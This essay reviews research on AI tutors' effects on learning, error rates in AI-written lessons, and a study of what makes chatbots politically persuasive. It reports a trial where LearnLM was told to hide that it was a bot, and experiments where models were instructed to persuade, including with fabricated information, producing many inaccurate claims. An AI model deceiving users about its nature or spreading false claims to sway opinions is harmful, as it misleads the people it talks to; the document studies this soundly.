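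The objections to the Taipei conversion apply here too. Half the questions on the maths test covered material taught during the trial, and students can improve quickly on a topic they have just studied. It would be better to compare the gain with the progress of the control classes over the same weeks, which is possible since the test firm put both tests on a common scale. Until someone does that, it is safer to say that a gain of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

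The announcement claims a larger gain, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for students in classes that met the 12-hour target. This corresponds to the report's estimate of 0.380 SD for completing 12 hours. That estimate is close to the average gain divided by the share of students who reached the target (0.258 / 0.69 = 0.37). This calculation is valid only if students who fell short gained nothing, even those who completed 11 hours. The report's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, implies a gain of about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, half the first estimate.

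### Tools that instructors designed themselves

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply-chain management. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later.

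The instructors built coaching chatbots that answered questions with questions, tutors for exam practice, and role-plays in which students had to get information out of a simulated client. Many also built tools that helped students find course material. The average class had tools for three teaching purposes.

The main measure was the score on exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. The researchers compared each class with earlier years of the same class, then checked whether the AI classes had improved more than the others. For example, if the average mark rose from 70 to 74 in an AI class and from 71 to 72 in a comparison class, the estimated effect would be 3 marks. Across the trial, the estimated effect was 0.32 SD when every student counted equally and 0.26 SD when every class counted equally. The confidence intervals again begin just above zero.

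As planned, the team excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments had changed substantially. This keeps the comparison with earlier years fair, but an instructor who introduces a new AI tool may well rewrite the exam too, so the rule could have removed some of the AI classes that changed most. After this and other exclusions, the learning results use 44 class-terms (one class in one term) from the trial, plus earlier years for comparison.

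Li and colleagues detected no change in engagement or satisfaction. However, the estimates were slightly negative and the intervals include falls of about 0.3 SD, so the results don't rule out a decline. The engagement measure was also a mix of attendance, homework completion and time online, depending on what each instructor had recorded.

In an end-of-term survey, 16 times as many students said that the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. Those who thought it had helped also agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot in the course, averaging 4.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 among those who thought it had made things worse. This may only mean that students who enjoy a course also like its tools. Official course ratings did not rise. Only 41% of students in the AI classes answered the survey, so the results may be too favourable.

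Li and colleagues attribute the learning gains to instructors' knowledge of their own classes, and contrast their results with those of trials that imposed a uniform tool. This is plausible, but they did not give any classes a standard tool for comparison. Their instructors had also agreed to design a tool and had technical support, so a university that told its staff to build chatbots might see less benefit.

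### A tutor that students seldom consulted

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gave hints instead of answers. Students who were behind in maths used both during the small-group remedial sessions they already attended.

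The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved but stayed in the analysis, which lowered the measured effect. The implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 SD.

Khanmigo probably contributed little to this gain. Students in the programme practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week and gained 0.0072 SD per hour. An earlier study of the same website without the AI tutor found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. In 14 of the 18 schools, students in the control grades also used other practice programs in their sessions at least some of the time.

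The message records show that little tutoring took place. Nearly every student (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent during exercises, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers don't necessarily mean students were lazy, since a question like "What is 6 times 8?" requires only a number.

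In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this produced no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The window had already been one click away, and perhaps the harder part for a confused student is working out what to ask.

The usage figures overstate the contrast with Sierra Leone because the hours there measure presence in a Gemini lesson, while the Tennessee figures measure messages from individual students. Google's report compares the 69% of its students who reached 12 hours with the roughly 5% who typically take up voluntary educational software. But the students in Sierra Leone used Gemini in scheduled lessons, in pairs where one student was not typing, and the researchers calculated their hours from attendance records.

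### Lower grades where few students used the tutor

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study an AI assistant before the university gave it to all 40,000 students. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. In autumn 2025, 15 instructors chosen at random from a group of 30 added it to their courses.

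Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, analysed results for 2,379 students. When they compared only sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the AI tutor. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

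These would be very large effects even for a tool that everybody used. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, in many cases after one session.

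So the assistant itself can hardly have caused most of the drop. Offering an official AI tool may have encouraged students to use other chatbots, which the course records would not show. The drop may also be due to chance. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers in one group could shift its average grade, and recorded participation depends partly on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets. Random assignment may not even out such differences among only 30 instructors.

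The assistant also did little tutoring. Instructors could switch it from giving direct answers to guiding students towards them, but only two had it in guiding mode at the end of term. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues may have found a real downside of introducing an AI tool into a course, but their trial provides little evidence about what happens when students work with a tutor for a whole term.

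Liu released the Maryland study together with a more encouraging one on Goblins, an AI maths tutor in Arizona schools. Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the frequent users may simply have been more motivated.

### How help can pass for learning

A student who completes her exercises with a chatbot's help can easily overestimate what she can do alone. Each step looks obvious once she has read it, but recognising a correct step is easier than producing one in an exam.

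Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the Taipei course, and her colleagues published the best-known trial in 2025. In it, 839 students at Turkish high schools practised maths with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or without AI, and then took an exam without help. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skills (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), reports that the unrestricted chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, compared with a difference of only 0.01 for the version that gave hints.

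Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those who had received hints wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A newer model than GPT-4 would make fewer mistakes in its solutions, which would raise practice marks further without giving students any more practice at solving problems alone.

Professional software developers can have the same difficulty. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code, with or without AI assistance. Riva and colleagues report that developers with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to do better, but they chose that approach themselves and may have been more curious or capable to begin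 with.

People may perform worse after losing AI help for reasons other than having learned less. Riva and colleagues also describe experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who lost their AI assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so irritation or a sudden change in working conditions may explain much of that result, and a test a week later is better evidence of what they learned.

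Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested what undergraduates learned and found a benefit from access to AI. The 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half of the laboratory groups could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on each computer, while the rest could use only traditional sources. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

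The group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards, which is about a third of a question on the five-question test. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The gain shrank by almost half in marks but only a quarter in SDs because scores on the second test were less spread out. This group also wrote better essays a week later, when nobody could use AI.

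Contractor and Reyes attribute the benefit to how students spent their time. With AI, students spent a little less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. The chatbot made this time more productive because it could explain difficult passages. But it could also write the essay, and a student who let it do so had less reason to learn the material. On average, students still learned more with AI.

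The chat records fit this account. Most AI users (61%) used it to help them understand or improve their work, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who let the AI write for them handed in better first essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. Students who used it as a tutor still scored higher on the test than the control group. However, the students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that the choice caused the difference. Those who delegated the essay may have cared less about the topic from the start. The 9% who delegated were also only about seven people, if about half of the 211 students had access.

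When asked how much AI had changed their test scores, the students with access to it gave an average answer close to the measured effect. The control group overestimated how much AI would have helped. Students who use AI therefore don't always misjudge its effect as the Turkish students did, though an accurate average can hide many individual overestimates and underestimates.

### Which explanations the trials can separate

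The four large trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Teachers' part | Students' use | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*) | Planned and led every session | About 15 hours of lessons | Maths test by an outside firm | +0.258 SD |
| 19 universities (Li and colleagues) | Designed the tools | Uneven | Exams without AI | +0.32 SD |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Supervised practice | Median student wrote on a third of practice days | Standard maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
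| Maryland (Liu and colleagues) | Chose materials and settings | About 15% ever used it | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

The table is consistent with three explanations. AI tutors may work when teachers are closely involved, they may work when students use them, or they may do badly when the measure is a grade awarded by 30 different instructors. Experiments that changed one thing at a time are more useful for choosing between these.

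The Turkish experiment is the best evidence that giving students answers harms learning, because it randomly assigned them to two versions of the same model. But the safer version also had hints from teachers, so withholding answers was not the only difference. Withholding answers is not enough to produce large gains, since Khanmigo did so and most students ignored it. It is also not always necessary for students to benefit. Contractor and Reyes's students had an ordinary chatbot that would write the whole essay, and on average they learned more than students without it.

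Making students study alone before using an AI tutor did not help in an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 students spend 25 minutes preparing for an economics test. Students with an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read for ten minutes before getting the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the delayed group would outscore the group with the tutor throughout. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant, so the experiment gives little support for delaying the tutor but does not prove that a delay is harmful.

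In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), Sebastian Gallegos tested whether students' marks improved when they were encouraged to use an AI tutor, and whether they improved when students were advised how to use it. About 300 econometrics students in Chile had access to a chatbot built for their course. Before the midterm exam, a random third received emails encouraging them to use it, and their marks did not improve. Before the final exam, a random half received advice on using it as a tutor, with prompts for generating practice questions and a reminder to check its answers. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final than the other half.

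Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the first result is weak evidence against adoption. The encouragement raised the share of users by only 11 percentage points. If each new user had gained 0.3 SD, the average would have risen by 0.03 SD, far too little to detect among 300 students. In the second result, the advice raised tutor-style use by only 10 points. If it worked only by getting students to switch to that style, each student who switched would have gained about 2 SD, which is implausibly large. More likely, the emails also helped students who already used the chatbot that way, or prompted extra revision, or the estimate is too high by chance.

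Testing whether AI adds anything to good practice software requires giving both groups the same software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes such a comparison among more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district. Students with AI support progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Oreopoulos and Low, summarising a companion experiment there, report that AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the gain on a short test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated. This again suggests caution about judging a tutor by how students perform right after it has helped them.

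None of these experiments randomly varied the teacher's involvement. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effect of using the chatbot more, because a teacher who plans a lesson around a chatbot ensures that the class opens it. In Sierra Leone the teachers planned such lessons, introduced the topic, helped pairs who were stuck and led the discussion afterwards. Students who spent the same 15 hours with Gemini and no teacher might have learned as much, or might have behaved like the students in Tennessee.

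## Factual errors in AI-written lessons and whether learners notice them

Students in a trial can learn more on average even if the AI tutor tells some of them things that are false. Someone has to read the tutor's messages to find out how often that happens. On Eedi, a mathematics website that hundreds of British secondary schools use, teachers read everything an AI tutor wrote before students saw it.

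### Teachers who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the website offered help. For 91 students, the help was a ready-written hint, while the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the software randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching.

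A human tutor supervised every LearnLM chat and could send each draft unchanged, edit it or replace it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they were told to revise a draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. Students had agreed beforehand that tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell which chats involved it. LearnLM was given a tutor's name and told not to let students know it was a bot. Hiding the AI made the comparison with human tutors fairer, but it also gave students less reason to doubt what they read.

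The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. In another 2% they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Most of the larger edits had little to do with mathematical accuracy. Of all edits, 44.3% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept generating questions for a student who was losing patience, and 19.5% changed the tone.

Five drafts, or 0.1% of the total, contained factual errors. Google Cloud presents this as the share of all messages with errors, but the researchers searched for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited. If a tutor overlooked an error and approved the draft, the error reached the student and wasn't counted. If tutors caught only half of the errors, there would have been ten, still fewer than one in 300 messages. The researchers didn't test how often tutors missed errors, which they could have done by planting some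 in the drafts.

LearnLM's task was also unusually easy. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. The software gave LearnLM the question, the student's answer, an explanation of the correct answer and the misconception behind the wrong answer, so LearnLM didn't have to solve the problem or work out where the student had gone wrong. The researchers say the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where questions rarely have one precise answer.

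Students corrected their original mistake 93.0% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. The first question of the next topic is a better measure of learning, because students answered it before getting any help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain. The researchers' 95% range for the true difference is −1.4 to +12.4 points, and they estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM did better. Since a teacher approved every message, the result applies to AI drafts reviewed by an expert, not to LearnLM alone. Eedi also warns in its newsletter that the trial is not definitive proof that AI tutoring works.

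### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

Most people who learn from a chatbot have no teacher checking its replies. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well learners catch errors on their own. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors on the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

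Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their ability.

Some people may have doubted a reply without pressing the button, so more than 15% may have noticed something wrong. But the practice scores suggest that many participants believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways to begin with, but only a very large difference would explain a gap of about 35 points.

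This gap measures the harm done when an error occurs, not the harm from using a typical chatbot. The planted errors concerned the topics participants were practising. If an error lowers scores by 35 points on the problems it affects, and a real chatbot gets one topic in a hundred wrong, the average loss is about a third of a point. That loss would be easy to miss in a classroom trial, but the error would still matter to the student who learned the wrong thing.

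The benefits of a chatbot can outweigh such losses. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI learned more even though nobody checked ChatGPT's replies before they read them. When the students wrote essays without AI a week later, graders rated content accuracy separately, and the AI group did at least as well on it, and possibly better. Errors may have mattered more with older models. The Hechinger Report mentions that ChatGPT's mistakes may have contributed to the disappointing test results in the Turkish school trial.

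### Why beginners are poor checkers

People usually notice a false statement because it conflicts with something they already know. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that p = 0.03 means there is a 97% chance that a treatment works. A statistician would object, because a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the treatment does nothing. A student new to the term has nothing to compare the explanation with.

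A learner could check a chatbot's answer, but first she would have to suspect that it was wrong. Tiffany Li told Stevens News that some study participants saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with what they knew, and that others assumed the chatbot knew better. When the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell more among participants who had less prior knowledge of statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors.

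The style of a reply also does little to help learners notice errors. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the concern that learners treat fluency as a sign of correctness, and chatbots can be just as fluent when they are wrong. In the planted-error study, participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its mistakes.

### How often current models guess

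The firm Artificial Analysis tests how AI models behave when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the current version of the test, which models must answer without web search or other tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the questions are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, and that the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. They define a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

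wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

This formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is a share of only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

Rates differ widely between leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2025 because Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions.

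Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its guessing rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 11%, so it gave four or five wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm reports a score of 48, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. With a guessing rate of 50%, that implies about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but also gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

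Beginners ask much easier questions than those in the test. If a model couldn't correctly answer two of every 100 questions in a course, a guessing rate of 59% would produce about one wrong answer per 100 questions, and a rate of 4% would produce fewer than one per 1,000. This assumes that models guess as often on easy questions as on hard ones, which the test can't show. A tutor with access to a textbook or a search engine might also do better.

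### Invented facts, wrong diagnoses and simplifications

Guessing rates measure how readily a model invents facts, and some inventions are obvious. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a statistics question about dog and cat owners on which the AI's feedback also mentioned birds and fish. A student may waste time on such an error but will probably notice it. Wrong explanations that sound convincing are the greater concern in the study. A student who doubts a general claim can at least look it up.

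A tutor can also misjudge the student's own work. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, distinguishes missed errors from false errors. A chatbot misses an error if it praises a student for writing 7 × 8 = 54, and reports a false error if it rejects a valid proof because the proof differs from the model answer. A textbook may not show whether the proof is valid, particularly if the proof is unusual.

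Feedback that calls a wrong answer correct is probably worse than feedback that calls a correct answer wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research finding that students have more difficulty detecting it. A student whose correct proof is marked wrong may argue or try again, but she has little reason to recheck a wrong answer that was marked right. In an adaptive course, the mistake could also raise the software's estimate of what she knows, so she gets less practice on the topic she misunderstood.

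Simplifications are harder to classify, because good teachers often use them. A pupil who learns that multiplying makes numbers bigger will do well until she has to multiply by a half. Whether the simplification was a mistake depends on the pupil's age and on whether somebody corrects it later. In an ordinary school, next year's teacher knows roughly what was in the textbook. If the pupil learned the simplification from an AI in a private chat, the next teacher may not know to correct it.

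### What each remedy can catch

A qualified teacher who reads the whole exchange can catch all of these errors, including a simplification that will cause the student trouble next year. But this takes time, and people use AI drafts mainly to save time. In the Eedi trial, 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was letting them support several students at once. Tutors who supervise more chats have less time for each draft, and if three-quarters of drafts need no changes, tutors may start approving them out of habit. Reviewing material in advance, as the Taipei team did with its practice problems, takes less time but can't cover replies to whatever a student writes.

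Grounding means giving the model a set text and instructing it to base its replies on that text. This should reduce invented facts on topics the text covers, although feedback on a question about only dogs and cats mentioned birds and fish. Grounding helps less with diagnosing why a student made a mistake, because a textbook doesn't describe that student's reasoning. Eedi partly solved this problem by linking each wrong option to a misconception, but that works only when students choose from a fixed set of answers. Set texts also contain simplifications of their own.

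Automatic checks work best where software can compute the right answer. A calculator would catch the error in a lesson that praises a learner for answering 7 × 8 = 54, and a script can test whether a program runs. Neither check can show whether an explanation makes sense or an unusual proof is valid. Another language model could check explanations, but it may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote them.

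Asking learners to verify what they read is the easiest safeguard to put in place, but the planted-error study suggests that it catches few errors, even when learners have a textbook and are paid for finding them. Checking is most realistic for isolated facts that are easy to look up. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier by changing how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners spot logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, with mixed effects on learning.

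A chatbot that always expresses uncertainty gives learners no clue about which replies are wrong. It would be more useful if it expressed doubt only when it was likely to be mistaken, which seems at least partly possible, judging by the low guessing rates of the two Gemini models. Tiffany Li also suggests that instructors might withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics. Students would then be better able to judge the replies, but they would have no chatbot when they are most likely to get stuck.

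## A study of 19 models on what makes AI persuasive and what it costs in accuracy

LearnLM rarely made factual errors on Eedi, where the software supplied the correct answers. Language models make far more errors when an operator instructs them to change people's minds about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults. About 19% of the models' factual claims were rated inaccurate, and the most effective ways of making the models persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

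The team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view, and then chatted with a model that had been told to argue for one side. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The 707 statements covered subjects such as health, housing, tax and immigration. The average chat lasted nine minutes and seven turns.

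A control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats and dogs. A chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale. An effect of 10 points could come from small movements by nearly everybody or large ones by a few, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

### Varying one thing at a time

An operator who wants a more persuasive chatbot can choose a larger model, train it further, change its instructions or give it information about the user. Operators of commercial products often change several of these at once, but the researchers assigned each one separately and at random. For example, about half of the political chats included personal information, regardless of the model and instructions, so comparing the two halves shows the effect of that information.

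The effect of model size was harder to isolate because each company trains its models differently. So the team took open models of very different sizes, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation. They measured size by the amount of computation used in each model's original training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.8 points.

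Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among the commercial models. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The team attributes this difference to post-training, since the two versions are probably the same size, but OpenAI's training methods are not public. The team estimates that using a hundred times more computation than the largest models of the time would have added only 3.2 points.

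### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were.

The other method used a reward model to predict how persuasive each reply would be. The team built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions before and after. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Barnes's essay had described a scenario in which this kind of data came from 30 million paid chats, about 500 times as many as the team had.

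The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 51% more persuasive, the largest gain from post-training in the study. Its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The percentage is high partly because the model started low. The same method improved the much larger Llama 3.1 405B by 28% and the commercial models by about 6% on average. The team suggests that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much.

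The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use this method to build highly persuasive systems. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop. But the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, so the experiment doesn't show that the small model could do as well without a large one.

### Instructions to use facts

In most of the conversations, the model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic set told it to persuade but suggested no method. Six others told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, describe what other people believe, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, or argue as politicians do in Parliament. The last set described all of these approaches and let the model choose.

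Telling models to use facts worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, a gain of 27%. Letting the model choose among approaches added 1.4 points. Storytelling made no difference, while moral appeals and listening at length did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers note that these methods may still work for human persuaders, who may seem more sincere than a chatbot when they ask about someone's feelings.

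The team attributes much of this pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

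The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change the length or tone of the replies. In the final experiment, models that described what other people believe made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Facts about other people's opinions may be weaker arguments than facts about the issue.

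A later experiment casts more doubt on the value of asking for facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people recruited through Prolific. It also tested the instruction to use facts, which had worked best in the British study. It used two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status, and measured how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than in a control group. Across the models as a whole, the instruction made no clear difference. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11.

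Chen and colleagues also had another model rate how strongly each conversation relied on sources and numbers. These ratings were almost unrelated to how far people's opinions moved.

The choice of issues may explain part of the disagreement. Many Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage, whereas few Britons will have known much about all 707 statements they might be assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the facts instruction added 1.4 points on ten issues chosen from opinion polls and 2.7 on a much wider set, but the models also differed between these comparisons, so this is only weak support. Unfamiliar issues also can't explain why the same instruction helped Claude and hurt GPT-5.

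### How the researchers checked the claims

The models made 466,769 checkable claims, too many for people to verify, so GPT-4o listed the claims in each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each one. It scored them from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

To test the method, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the software's, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but it leaves room for mistakes on individual claims. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the software scored the models that made the most errors. A search engine may also fail to find support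 for an obscure but correct statistic.

A conversation could be more misleading than its accuracy score suggests. The score doesn't measure selective presentation, so a chatbot that made 25 true but one-sided claims could score 100. The share of accurate claims also doesn't distinguish a wrong date from an invented study that the whole argument depends on.

### What each gain cost

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in points. All the results come from Hackenburg and colleagues.

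| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation, open models | +1.8 | about +5 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instructions to use facts | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

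Increasing the open models' size made them both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. But accuracy fell when the team pushed a model of a given size to be more persuasive. When told to use high-quality facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made many more claims, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

Newer or larger commercial models were not necessarily more truthful. In the second experiment, about 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier.

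The team also estimated how persuasive an operator could make a chatbot by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal information. They used a statistical model to predict which conditions would persuade most, and measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of them, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

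### Whether false claims persuade

Persuasive chatbots might make more false claims because falsehoods persuade people, or because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones. The evidence favours the second explanation, but only moderately.

In one part of the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts instruction, and the best estimate of its persuasiveness was slightly lower. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result can't show how persuasive a chatbot could be with well-chosen lies.

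The team also compared all the conditions within each experiment, holding the total number of claims constant, and found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the final experiment, an extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and an extra inaccurate one with almost no gain. These are averages across conditions that differed in other ways, so they don't prove that people recognised the false claims.

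If false claims are only a by-product, an operator could remove many of them without losing much influence. But people who talk to a system that hasn't been corrected still hear them. The experiment with planted errors in a statistics tutor suggests that few people would notice. Someone may also come away believing a false statistic even if their opinion about the policy doesn't change.

### What researchers mean by a personalised message

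Researchers disagree about whether tailoring makes AI arguments more persuasive, partly because they have tailored different things and compared the results with different alternatives.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched short messages to a reader's politics or personality. In one experiment, people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when they fitted their ideology. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another was willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages. The advantage over a neutral message could be smaller, because the experiment compared messages that fit with ones that didn't, and a conservative message may put a liberal reader off. The experiment measured how persuasive people found the messages and how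 much they would donate, not whether they changed their minds about a policy.

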